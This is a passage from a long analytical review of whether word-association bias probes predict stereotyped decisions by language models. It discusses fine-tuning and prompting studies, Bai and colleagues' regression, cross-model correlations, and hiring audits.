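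The probe correlated with bias in the fine-tuned model, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across social groups. But when the researchers changed the bias of the original model, the fine-tuned model's bias hardly changed. They tried applying a debiasing algorithm at many strengths, adding random noise to the embeddings, and skipping pretraining. After debiasing, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she". Only the toxicity task showed some improvement, when they added noise or skipped pretraining, and the largest biases remained.

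The researchers attribute this to cultural patterns shared by the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. In their regression for occupations, a 10% rise in the share of biographies using "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's success rate for women relative to men. A drop in the probe's score as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. An evaluator with the fine-tuning data could therefore learn most of what the probe would add by counting pronouns. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) likewise attribute the gap between intrinsic and extrinsic measures to biases in the training examples and their labels.

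Pretraining still made bias harder to remove by changing the fine-tuning data. Balancing the pronouns in the biographies did little to reduce bias in the pretrained model. Deleting every comment that mentioned a social group helped only if the model had not been pretrained. Even after the deletions, a pretrained model labeled the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because it had learned how people use the word online.

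Other experiments found that reducing a model's bias early can make its later behavior fairer. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers trained a model on one task with a method that reduces bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without that method, and some of the benefit carried over. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained three newer models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who struggles to repay loans. The models then made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income in most settings. This intervention may have worked better because those questions are much closer to the final decisions than the word associations that Steed's team removed.

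### Why prompting gave a different answer

Most people now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which doesn't change its weights (the numbers it learned in training). In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation, and again from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two measures correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On questions about other social groups, the lowest correlation for each type of group ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

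These correlations describe the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. In Llama 3 8B, the average bias on sentences with only one correct answer fell from 27.7% to 7.3% with a prompt, although most occupations still leaned the same way. When the prompt began with statements that reversed the stereotypes, the pattern changed too. The correlation in that model fell to −0.62, so a forecast based on the original scores would have been worse than guessing.

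Steed and colleagues and Sivakumar and colleagues both found that biases before adaptation correlate with biases after it. Steed and colleagues also showed that changing the biases before adaptation barely changed those after it. Sivakumar and colleagues, who studied prompting, make no claim about causes, so their findings conflict less than it seems with those of Steed and colleagues.

The prompting correlations are probably so high partly because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning alters them using data with its own stereotypes. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same sentences and the same measure before and after prompting. They did this to avoid the mismatched metrics of earlier work, but it makes their comparison more like repeating a test than predicting a new behavior. Steed and colleagues had compared results on short invented sentences with mistakes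 in classifying real biographies. To find out whether the unchanged weights or the matching tests matter more, researchers could prompt a model to classify those biographies and see whether its WinoBias scores predict its mistakes.

### What a matched test can forecast

The correspondence principle has only weak support for the IAT in people, but it has much stronger support here, at least for pronouns. Matching a test to a task also limits what the test can predict. A WEAT built from the jobs in WinoBias predicts mistakes about those jobs, but nobody has shown that it predicts anything about loans or medical advice. Katô and Miyao needed the task's own sentences to build it, and an evaluator who has those sentences can usually run the task itself. The matched test saves work mainly when the task is laborious to run, such as when a developer choosing among 45 embeddings would otherwise have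 to train a separate system on each.

This is a problem for using the Word Association Test as an early warning, because an evaluator can't match a probe to a decision nobody has thought of. Bai and colleagues report that their prompts predict GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings do, but they wrote those decisions to resemble the probe. A better test would take the probe's words from one task and the decisions from another. The embedding studies that came closest to this mostly found weak or inconsistent correlations.

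## Does the Word Association Test predict decisions made in the same prompt?

Bai and colleagues, who designed the Word Association Test, provide the strongest evidence that it predicts behavior. They wrote a decision task to match each of their 21 word lists, then had GPT-4 complete a list and a decision in one prompt. GPT-4 was more likely to make a stereotyped decision when its completed list was more stereotyped.

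### The Relative Decision Test

The decision task, called the Relative Decision Test, has two steps. In the workshop version, the model first writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple. It then decides who should lead each of the couple's two workshops, one on home and one on management. The decision scores 1 if Julia gets the home workshop and 0 if Ben does. The average over many prompts is the share of stereotyped decisions, and 0.5 means no bias.

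In one hiring version, GPT-4 wrote profiles of two 40-year-old job applicants, Brad Murphy and Tremayne Robinson, and advertisements for an executive and a secretary. It tended to recommend that Brad apply for the executive job and Tremayne for the secretarial one. Bai and colleagues later replaced the names with accents, such as a strong English or African accent, and got similar results.

The researchers started with profiles because a model that would answer a blunt question about race cautiously may be less cautious when writing a profile, and because new profiles make every prompt slightly different, so no single wording determines the result. They asked for relative decisions because human IAT scores predict comparisons between groups better than other judgments.

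Across the eight models, 64.7% of decisions were stereotyped. The rate ranged from 60.4% for Alpaca-7B to 72.0% for Claude 3 Sonnet, with GPT-4 at 65.2%. Hiring decisions were among the most biased, at 72% to 78% depending on the ethnic group. These averages exclude decisions that models refused to make.

Three other sets of prompts gave overall averages between 62% and 64%, so the general bias doesn't depend on one wording. Results for a single stereotype vary much more with the wording. GPT-4 gave the more powerful role to the man in 60% of decisions with the original prompts, but in 26% with one of the alternative sets.

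In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman was not surprised that the models showed bias. Safety training mainly changes how a model answers prompts like those in the training, and so many other prompts are possible that a researcher can easily find some that reveal a bias. The size of the effect depends on which prompts the researcher samples. Hullman suggests asking how often a task is likely to come up in real use. By that standard, recommending applicants for jobs matters more than choosing keywords for a drawing competition.

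Even in the hiring version, the model invents the evidence, which is an important difference from real recruitment. In a reply about leadership, GPT-4 made Jason the head of a project because he was confident and dominant, and made Sandra the supporter because she was submissive and obedient, but it had just written both descriptions itself. The stereotype may therefore have entered through the profiles, with the decision following from them. A model that screens real applicants receives their résumés and has less room to invent.

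### What the regression found

GPT-4 is only one model, so running the two tests separately gives one average for each stereotype and no way to pair individual answers. Bai and colleagues therefore treated each response as if it came from a different individual. They asked for the word list and the decision in the same prompt, so that each list could be paired with a decision.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with a score. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For 617 responses, the result was:

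log odds of a stereotyped decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.986 runs from 0.753 to 1.219. Since e^0.986 is 2.68, Bai and colleagues write that the chance of a discriminatory decision increases by approximately 2.68 for each unit of the score. But 2.68 is a ratio of odds, not of chances. The equation gives these chances:

| Association score | Odds of a stereotyped decision | Chance of a stereotyped decision |
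|---|---|---|
| −1 (every word against the stereotype) | 0.59 | 37% |
| 0 (no bias) | 1.58 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.59 | 72% |
| 1 (every word follows the stereotype) | 4.23 | 81% |

Going from a score of 0 to a score of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.68, but raises the chance only from 61% to 81%. If the chance had started at 50%, the same rise would take it to 73%, with a confidence interval of 68% to 77%. One unit is a large step, from an unbiased list to a completely stereotyped one. A rise of 0.2 takes the chance from 61% to about 66%.

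Even when GPT-4 divided the words evenly, the equation predicts a stereotyped decision 61% of the time (second row). An even division on the probe therefore doesn't show that a model's decisions will be free of stereotypes.

A rough conversion of the regression's fit gives a correlation of about 0.33 between the score and the decision. That is over three times the average of 0.10 that Kurdi and colleagues found for the human IAT, though theirs is a correlation across people and this one is across responses from a single model. The 0.33 is close to the 0.37 they found in the 13 human studies that met all their conditions.

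A correlation of this size helps to rank responses by their risk of a stereotyped decision but hardly improves yes-or-no predictions. The published fit implies that about 70% of the 617 decisions were stereotyped, so always guessing "stereotyped" would be right about that often. The equation would change that guess only for scores below −0.46, where the list is strongly counter-stereotypical. Bai and colleagues did not report accuracy because, they say, they wanted to measure the strength of the relationship.

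### Embeddings and a second model

The word lists predicted GPT-4's decisions much better than embeddings did. Pseudo-*R*², a measure of fit where 0 means that a predictor adds nothing, was 0.097 for the word lists and 0.015 for the embeddings. The comparison is weakened because the embeddings came from separate OpenAI models, which may have learned from different data.

Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with an open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose own representations they could examine. They also reran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, the least random setting.

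| Model | Cases | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) | Where a one-unit rise takes an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, default temperature | 617 responses | 0.99 (0.75 to 1.22) | 73% |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 210 pairs of prompts | 2.21 (1.64 to 2.78) | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B, temperature 0.3 | 210 pairs of prompts | 0.94 (0.18 to 1.69) | 72% |

The Llama coefficient is close to the original GPT-4 coefficient, but its interval is so wide that a one-unit rise could raise a 50% probability to anywhere from 54% to 84%. The word lists again predicted decisions better than the embeddings, which this time came from the model's last layer. Removing the dominant directions from those embeddings didn't help, although doing so had improved embeddings from other models in earlier work.

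The word lists also have an advantage over embedding scores in these comparisons if the model writes its list and makes its decision in one conversation. The list is then in the model's context when it makes the decision, while researchers calculate the embedding score separately and don't include it in the prompt. The lists could therefore predict decisions better by influencing them, even if they were no better at measuring an association.

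### Did the first answer influence the second?

A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. When GPT-4 picks someone to lead the home workshop, it may already have written "Julia" after "home" in its word list. If it then picks Julia, the choice could simply follow from that earlier pairing.

Suppose GPT-4 receives the same prompt twice and by chance writes a more stereotyped list the second time. Its weights haven't changed, so its underlying associations are the same. If the second decision also tends to be more stereotyped, the list must have influenced it, either directly or through the profiles written in between. Any part of the correlation that comes from chance differences between lists is therefore an effect of text earlier in the conversation, and can't show that a lasting association affects decisions.

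Prompts also differ in their names and words, which could produce a more useful correlation, since an evaluator would want a probe to detect the effects of such differences. For example, "grandma" and "grandpa" might evoke a stronger stereotype about science than "girl" and "boy" do, making both the list and the decision more biased. The regression coefficient doesn't separate these effects from those of earlier text.

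Earlier text in a prompt probably affects a model's later choices. In Sivakumar and colleagues' prompting experiments, statements that reversed the stereotypes were enough to reverse the pattern of one model's choices. A model's own word list could have a similar effect, because it gives about a dozen examples of which words go with which name.

The rerun of GPT-4 at temperature 0 is some evidence on the other side. The coefficient more than doubled, and with little randomness left, most of the variation must come from differences between prompts. But Bai and colleagues describe the rerun as 210 prompts for each task without saying whether each association prompt shared a conversation with its decision prompt. If they did share one, the model could still have copied its earlier answers; otherwise, the rerun would be much stronger evidence than the original regression.

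Asking for the decision first wouldn't solve the problem, because the decision could then influence the list. A better experiment would give GPT-4 a word list that someone else had filled in, sometimes following the stereotype and sometimes reversing it. The researchers could then measure how often the decisions matched the list to learn how much earlier text can influence them by itself. They could also run the two tasks in separate conversations and compare the averages.

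### Are the two tasks different enough?

For 11 of the 21 decisions in Bai and colleagues' published prompts, the two options come directly from the probe's word lists. For example, the word list about Julia and Ben includes "home" and "management", which are also the topics of their workshops. The model in effect answers the same question twice, with a short story about the couple in between.

The other ten decisions offer options that don't reuse the probe's words. The hiring prompts use job titles, the religion prompts offer invitations to a service or a party, and the guilt prompts contrast crimes such as armed robbery and money laundering. Predicting these decisions is harder and more informative. Bai and colleagues report that the strength of the relationship differs between race, gender, religion and health, but these categories don't separate decisions that reuse the probe's words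 from those that don't. Fitting the regression separately to each of these two kinds of decision would show how much of the relationship depends on repeated words.

Bai and colleagues deliberately matched the decision tasks to the association tests. They argue that earlier studies found little connection between embeddings and applications partly because the tests and tasks concerned different things, and Katô and Miyao's work on pronouns supports this. Starting with a close match was sensible because a probe that failed there would probably not predict other decisions either, though success there is less informative. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the correlation "serves primarily as a sanity check" and that its value for other kinds of decision remains an open question.

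### Mixing different stereotypes

The regression pools responses about many stereotypes and has no term for which stereotype each response concerns. This can produce a correlation even when the score predicts nothing within any one stereotype, as an invented example with two of them shows:

| Stereotype | Association score in every response | Stereotyped decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and science | 0.2 | 60% |
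| Age | 0.8 | 73% |

A regression on the combined responses gives a coefficient of 0.98, almost the same as the published one. But the score never varies within either stereotype, so it can't predict which decisions about age will be biased. The difference in decisions between the two stereotypes might come from something else, such as how the two scenarios are worded.

A pattern like this could still help an evaluator choose which stereotypes to investigate first, but the sample would then be 21 stereotypes rather than 617 responses. The published confidence interval treats every response as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

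Pooling can also hide a real relationship. When Bai and colleagues ran the two tests separately in their large evaluation, GPT-4 had an association score of 0.998 for skin tone, but only 46% of its decisions were stereotyped. For the names meant to suggest African, Hispanic, Asian and Arab origins, its association scores were all slightly or well below zero, yet 72% to 84% of its hiring decisions were stereotyped. If the combined prompts followed the same pattern, differences between stereotypes would have weakened the overall correlation. Other researchers could check this by adding a term for each stereotype to the analysis, since Bai and colleagues have published the models' responses.

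### What an evaluator can infer

The evidence supports a link in GPT-4 between a word list and a closely matched decision made in the same conversation. The smaller Llama analysis suggests the same link. Bai and colleagues caution against generalizing the comparison with embeddings to other models, and the same caution should apply to the link itself, since they analyzed it in only two models.

Even if the link comes entirely from earlier text, it could matter in practice. An assistant working on a long task keeps rereading what it has written, so a stereotyped note early on might affect a decision an hour later. But someone who uses the probe as an early warning runs the word list in one conversation to predict decisions in thousands of others, where the model will never have seen the list.

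## Does the link hold when associations and decisions are measured separately?

Two studies gave each model an association probe and a separate decision task, then correlated the scores across models. Abdullah X did this for social status, and *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) did it for altruism. Neither found a reliable correlation. Three other studies found biased associations and biased decisions in the same models but didn't correlate the two. Two of these three published enough figures to calculate correlations, which are mostly positive.

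### Elite surnames in Chile

Some Chilean surnames suggest wealth because many families with those names live in Santiago's elite neighborhoods. Abdullah X compared ten of these surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare names served as a control because a model might react to an unusual name regardless of the status it suggests.

To measure the association, the study gave models a person's surname and had them divide 100 probability points among universities of different prestige, and another 100 among types of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points given to the high-status outcomes. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts across all tasks.

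Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points than common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more. The smallest gap, six points for GPT-5.4 Nano, was not statistically significant. Elite surnames also scored higher than rare ones in all eight models, so unusual spelling can't explain the result.

The models then scored the study's matched applicant files. Average scores for the elite-surname and common-surname versions differed by 0.01 points for Gemini and 0.05 points for Claude.

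A real bias could still exist when the measured difference is small, if the measurement is noisy. The study therefore set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance and used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any effect larger than that. Five models passed, including Gemini and Claude. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to pass. Llama 4 Maverick favored elite names by 0.095 standard deviations, which was too close to the margin for the test to rule out a larger effect.

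Gemini and Claude are the most informative cases because they had the strongest associations of the eight models, and the results rule out all but a very small effect on their decisions. An evaluator who took their association scores as a warning of unfair admissions or hiring would have been wrong, at least for files like these.

The files gave the models a lot of evidence, and the main version stated how much weight each kind should carry. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the scores those weights implied, so a surname could have had almost no effect. But removing the weights didn't reveal a reliable preference for elite names, and neither did moving the name into the file's metadata.

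Another possible explanation is that the bias changed direction between tasks. An elite surname might help a fellowship applicant and hurt someone asking for legal aid, and the two effects would cancel in the average. However, after correction for the number of tests, no single kind of decision showed a statistically significant difference between elite and common surnames.

Names did affect Qwen 3.7 Max's scores, though not through status. Compared with files that had no name, it scored files 2.7 points lower with an elite surname, 3.3 lower with a common one and 5.8 lower with a rare one. The association probe did not detect this because it measured only what a surname suggests about schooling.

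In a second version of the probe, models could answer that a surname alone was not enough information. Four models gave that answer every time, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max, which had given elite surnames 41 and 37 extra points when they could not decline. A probe that forces an answer can therefore measure an inference that a model would not state if it could decline.

### How little eight models can show

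Across the eight models, association scores correlated with decision effects at 0.20. Abdullah X concludes that association did not reliably predict decisions, but warns that the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, or more strongly positive than almost any in the human IAT literature.

Cross-model studies will always have this problem, because each model counts as one case no matter how many prompts it answers. For different numbers of models, the table shows how precise an estimated correlation of 0.20 would be and how large a true correlation must be for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

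| Models | 95% interval around an observed *r* of 0.20 | True *r* that the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.59 to 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 24 | −0.22 to 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 54 | −0.07 to 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 85 | −0.01 to 0.40 | 0.30 |

Researchers would need about 780 models to detect a correlation of 0.10, the average for the human IAT. The models would also need to be independent, but many are closely related.

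The eight models used the scoring scale very differently, so it makes sense to express each decision effect in standard deviations instead of points. This changes the correlation from 0.20 to −0.19. With so few models, a single one can change the sign of the correlation, which rises to 0.41 when Llama 4 Maverick is also left out.

The surname study also had very little bias to predict. The eight decision effects have a standard deviation of 0.68 points, while sampling error alone would produce about 1.2, judging by their confidence intervals. Most of the variation between models could therefore be noise, which no probe could predict. The study is good evidence that strong associations can exist without biased decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether a probe could pick out the worst model in a group where some models do discriminate.

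Abdullah X also ran a finer analysis of 80 cases, each a pair of one elite and one common surname in one model, and found a correlation of 0.065. If all 80 cases were independent, the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong correlation but not one of 0.10. The true interval is wider because the cases reuse the same eight models and ten pairs of names.

Nobody yet knows how repeatable the decision effects are. The plan included repeated runs and an English version, but these never ran because spending had already reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75.

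### Altruism in 24 models

Andric studied a different subject with three times as many models. Each model sorted 32 words into "self-interest" or "other-interest". The scoring followed the Word Association Test, so a model scored 1 if it put every positive word under "other-interest" and every negative word under "self-interest". To measure behavior, Andric had the models advise a friend in 17 scenarios with only two options, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it.

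The scores correlated at 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.57. A pilot with eight models had given −0.63, with an interval from about −0.92 to 0.13. Despite their opposite signs, both results are compatible with a true correlation that is zero, slightly positive, or slightly negative.

The probe was unlikely to predict behavior. Its positive words included "selfless", "charitable" and "altruistic", and the negative ones included "selfish" and "greedy". A model can sort these words correctly from their meanings alone, and Andric accepts that the scores reflect explicit knowledge of meaning more than a hidden attitude. The average score was 0.87, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9.

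When nearly everyone gets a high score, the remaining differences are small and the correlation shrinks. Psychologists call this restriction of range. If *u* is the standard deviation of the scores in the study divided by their standard deviation in a more varied group, then roughly:

*r* in the study = *u* × *r* in the varied group / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

Here the *r* under the root is also the correlation in the varied group. Suppose that correlation is 0.50 and the study has only half the usual spread of scores. The correlation in the study should then be 0.25/√(0.75 + 0.0625), or 0.28, and 24 models would probably be too few to detect it.

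Behavior varied more, from 48% altruistic choices for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But each model faced only 17 scenarios, repeated three times with little randomness in its responses. Changing its choice in one scenario would move a model's score by six percentage points, and the standard deviation across models was only nine points. A different set of scenarios might have ranked the models quite differently.

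An earlier version of the task offered a third, balanced option, and every model chose it every time. A correlation can't be calculated when behavior never varies. The two-option format fixed that problem, but its choices are more extreme than those most people face.

The result is weak evidence about discrimination because being kind to a stranger is different from treating two groups alike. But it does show that a probe can fail when every model gives the socially approved answer, since the scores then don't distinguish models that act on that answer from models that don't.

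### The same data can support opposite answers

A correlation across models answers a different question from a correlation across stereotypes within one model. In this invented example, two models take a probe and a decision task for three stereotypes, and zero means no bias on either:

| | Association score | Decision bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, race | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Model A, gender | 0.6 | 0.10 |
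| Model A, age | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Model A, average** | **0.6** | **0.10** |
| Model B, race | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Model B, gender | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Model B, age | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| **Model B, average** | **0.4** | **0.30** |

Within each model, decision bias rises by 0.05 whenever the association score rises by 0.3, so the correlation is 1. But model A has stronger associations than model B and shows only a third as much decision bias. If all six rows were pooled, the correlation would be exactly zero.

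All three results are correct. A developer who has already chosen model A can use the probe to decide which stereotype to audit first. But the probe would mislead a hospital choosing between the two models, because the model with the lower score treats people worse. This could easily happen if training taught model A to ignore a person's group when making decisions but didn't change its word associations. The debate over the bias of crowds centered on a similar distinction, between people and the places where they live.

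Real models may show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models rate people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, such as friendliness and ambition. The models also chose between two candidates who differed only in region, in nine situations that included jobs, university places and romance. The ratings are an explicit measure, not an association probe, but the problem of levels is the same.

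Claude Sonnet 5 rated the regions most alike, with an average standard deviation of 0.43 on the five-point scale, yet it tied with Qwen3.7-Plus for the strongest regional preferences in decisions. GLM-5.2 had the most varied ratings, at 0.66, and the weakest preferences in decisions. Across the six models, the average spread of ratings and the average strength of preferences in decisions correlate at about −0.66.

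Within each model, the regions rated higher are probably also the ones chosen more often. Di and colleagues found that richer and better-connected regions tended to receive higher competence ratings and to win more of the choices. A model's ratings could therefore help predict which regions it will favor, even though the model with the mildest ratings is not the fairest.

The negative correlation across models deserves little weight because there are only six models, and their bias scores are all so close to the maximum that they barely differ. A region's decision score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of this share across regions. The maximum is 0.30, which a model would reach if it ranked all 34 regions in a fixed order and always chose the higher one. The six models average between 0.26 and 0.28.

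The preferences may be consistent but not strong. A model that very slightly prefers Shanghai will still choose it every time if it must pick between two otherwise identical candidates. A forced choice between equals can therefore give slight and strong preferences the same score.

Researchers can also mix levels of analysis without meaning to. Oldenhof and colleagues correlated word associations with direct ratings of Straattaal, but pooled differences between models with differences between instructions. Telling a model to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered its scores on both tests, so part of the correlation may come from the instructions and would appear even if the models were identical.

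### Studies that find both biases

The studies that look most favorable to association probes did not test whether associations predict decisions. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, ten models assigned adjectives to two writers, one using standard German and the other a dialect. In separate prompts, the models wrote profiles of the two writers and matched each writer with options such as a job as a psychiatrist or a farmworker. The study tested 120 combinations of model, trait and way of presenting the dialect, and found a significant difference between the writers in 113 on the adjective task and 117 on the decision task. Most differences matched the stereotype, but the study did not calculate whether larger differences on one task went with larger differences on the other.

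The word lists and the decisions usually disagreed on the trait "friendly." Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, and when the nine open models read real passages in dialect, all nine made decisions that fit this view. For example, they matched the dialect writer with a chatty new colleague instead of a distant one. On the word lists, however, eight of the nine leaned toward calling the dialect writer unfriendly, though a few of those leanings were slight. An evaluator who used the word lists to predict the direction of the decisions would usually have been wrong.

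The mismatch may arise more because the two tasks measured different things than because of a real conflict within the models. Calling someone hostile judges their character, whereas assigning them a chatty colleague is a guess about whom they would get along with.

In a rough test using the published effect sizes, models with stronger stereotypes on the word lists tended to make more stereotyped decisions. Ranking the nine open models on each task gives twelve rank correlations, two for each of six traits (one with the dialect named and one with it shown in a passage). They range from −0.15 to 0.90 and average about 0.45, and ten are positive. The calculation excludes GPT-5 Mini because its published effect sizes don't seem to match the biases the paper reports for it elsewhere. Each correlation is imprecise, and the twelve are not independent because they come from the same nine models.

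Model size could explain much of this. When the larger and smaller versions of a model differed significantly in their reaction to dialect passages, the larger one was more biased in 18 of 20 word-list comparisons and all 22 decision comparisons. A probe can still forecast decisions if size drives both scores, but an evaluator who already knows a model's size might learn little more from the probe. The nine models are too few to separate the probe's contribution from the effect of size.

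*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* also reports association and decision biases without correlating them. The researchers gave seven models the word lists, then had them act as scheduling agents with one medical appointment to give to either a cisgender or a transgender patient. They drew 100 pairs of patients from an invented list and showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

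The word lists mostly linked "transgender" with negative words, but the appointments didn't consistently go to cisgender patients. OpenAI's and Google's models gave transgender patients more appointments for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favored cisgender patients for gynecology, breast care and prostate examinations.

A score for how negatively a model regards a group could not have predicted this pattern, because the direction of the bias depended on the medical service. The models' decisions seem to reflect specific assumptions about who needs which kind of care. A probe that paired "transgender" and "cisgender" with the names of medical services might predict the pattern better, but it would be almost the same test as the scheduling question.

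The extra appointments are also hard to score. More access to mental health care may benefit a transgender patient, but the models' explanations suggest that the decisions rested on an assumption that being transgender made the patient vulnerable. Such decisions would count as favorable on a single measure of "bias against" a group.

### A correlation hidden in a survey of 54 models

The largest dataset gives the most encouraging result. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* tested models with word lists and relative decisions about race, gender, religion and health, based on the tests of Bai and colleagues. It published an association score and a decision score for each of 54 models and averaged them into an overall bias score, but did not report how the two were related. The published scores correlate at about 0.59.

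If the scores jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 means that about 70% of the models above the median on the word lists are also above the median in decisions. The word lists and the decisions came in separate prompts, which avoids the main weakness of the regression by Bai and colleagues.

The 54 models in the sample are not all independent. They include three versions of Llama 2 7B and three of Mistral 7B v0.2 that differ only in the numerical precision of their weights, along with several other close relatives. If all 54 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from 0.39 to 0.74. If the sample were equivalent to only 20 independent models, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, which still excludes zero. The correlation is still 0.51 without the four models that had the lowest decision scores, so it doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

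The probe predicted decisions badly for some models. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.6% on the word lists, which is almost neutral, but 71% on decisions. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 28% on the word lists and 90% on decisions. Low association scores were therefore poor evidence of fair decisions, and 41 of the 54 models scored at least 80% on decisions anyway.

As in the original tests, the decisions were relative, resembled the probe and relied on profiles that the models had made up. In the Chilean study, the models scored one applicant at a time and had evidence to use. These differences could explain why the correlation was lower in the Chilean study (0.20 versus 0.59). The gap could also be due to chance, since the interval around the Chilean result easily includes 0.59.

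More troublingly, the 0.59 may partly reflect how willing the models were to answer. The survey scores any decision that fits neither the stereotype nor its reverse as 0, which would seem to include refusals and garbled replies. Suppose two models would each score 0.8 on both tests if they always answered, but one refuses half the prompts on each test. If each refusal counts as 0, that model scores 0.4 on both. Across many such models with different refusal rates, the two tests would correlate perfectly even though every model had the same associations and the same decision bias. Gemma 2 27B, the least biased model in the survey, has a decision score of exactly 0, which could mean perfect balance or no usable answers.

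*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) first estimates how often a model gives a valid answer, then separately measures the association using only valid answers. Its version of the IAT tests whether a model sorts words less accurately when the category labels are paired against a stereotype, such as "female" with "career".

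Accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 drop could be chance. All three models gave valid answers more than 98% of the time, so refusals can't explain the differences. Applying the same method to the survey's raw responses would show how much of the 0.59 remains once refusals no longer count as fairness.

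## Do association scores match bias in hiring audits and agent tasks?

Most realistic studies of biased decisions don't give the same models an association probe. Researchers who audit hiring, for example, show a model thousands of résumés and measure whom it favors, but they don't ask it to sort words. Their results can be used to test the direction of a forecast, such as whether models that link "black" with unpleasant words also turn down Black applicants, but not whether models with stronger associations discriminate more. The surname study by Abdullah X is an exception. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also reports association tests of word embeddings alongside a recruitment audit, but its six models are too few to estimate a correlation across models precisely.

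Given Bai and colleagues' word lists, models paired "black" with negative words and guilt, and women with home and powerlessness. An evaluator would therefore expect hiring models to favor White applicants, and to favor men at least for technical and senior jobs. The prediction about race is less certain because auditors signal race with names. GPT-4's association scores were below zero for names but not for color words, so an evaluator who had tested names would have predicted the opposite racial preference.

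### Audits in which White or male names did better

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers. A recruiter can use such a model to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. They put different names at the top of 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the most similar tenth for each job. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Among men's names, White names were ahead of Black names in every test.

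These percentages measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was. The result for race also depends on how common the names are. The researchers had chosen White names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of text, to match the two groups' shares of the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names were ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. White applicants might still benefit in practice if their names are more common. But a preference for common names is different from linking Black people with bad qualities, which is what the race probes try to measure.

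This audit also resembles an association probe more than the others do, because it ranks résumés by cosine similarity, the same calculation that the Word Embedding Association Test applies to single words. Association scores should therefore be most likely to predict bias in this audit.

Some audits of models that generate text found bias in the same direction. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) describes a study by Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi, who had open models choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job ads from India. The models recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs. *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men* lists six models for this study, all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *What's in a Name?* (2024) found that advice from GPT-4 and other models disadvantaged names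 associated with minorities and women.

### Audits that found the reverse, or almost nothing

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and similar clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models read the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's video interview, then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

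The models rated women moderately higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 kept this pattern when it saw only résumés, when the prompt cited anti-discrimination rules, and when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the preference may come from training meant to correct bias.

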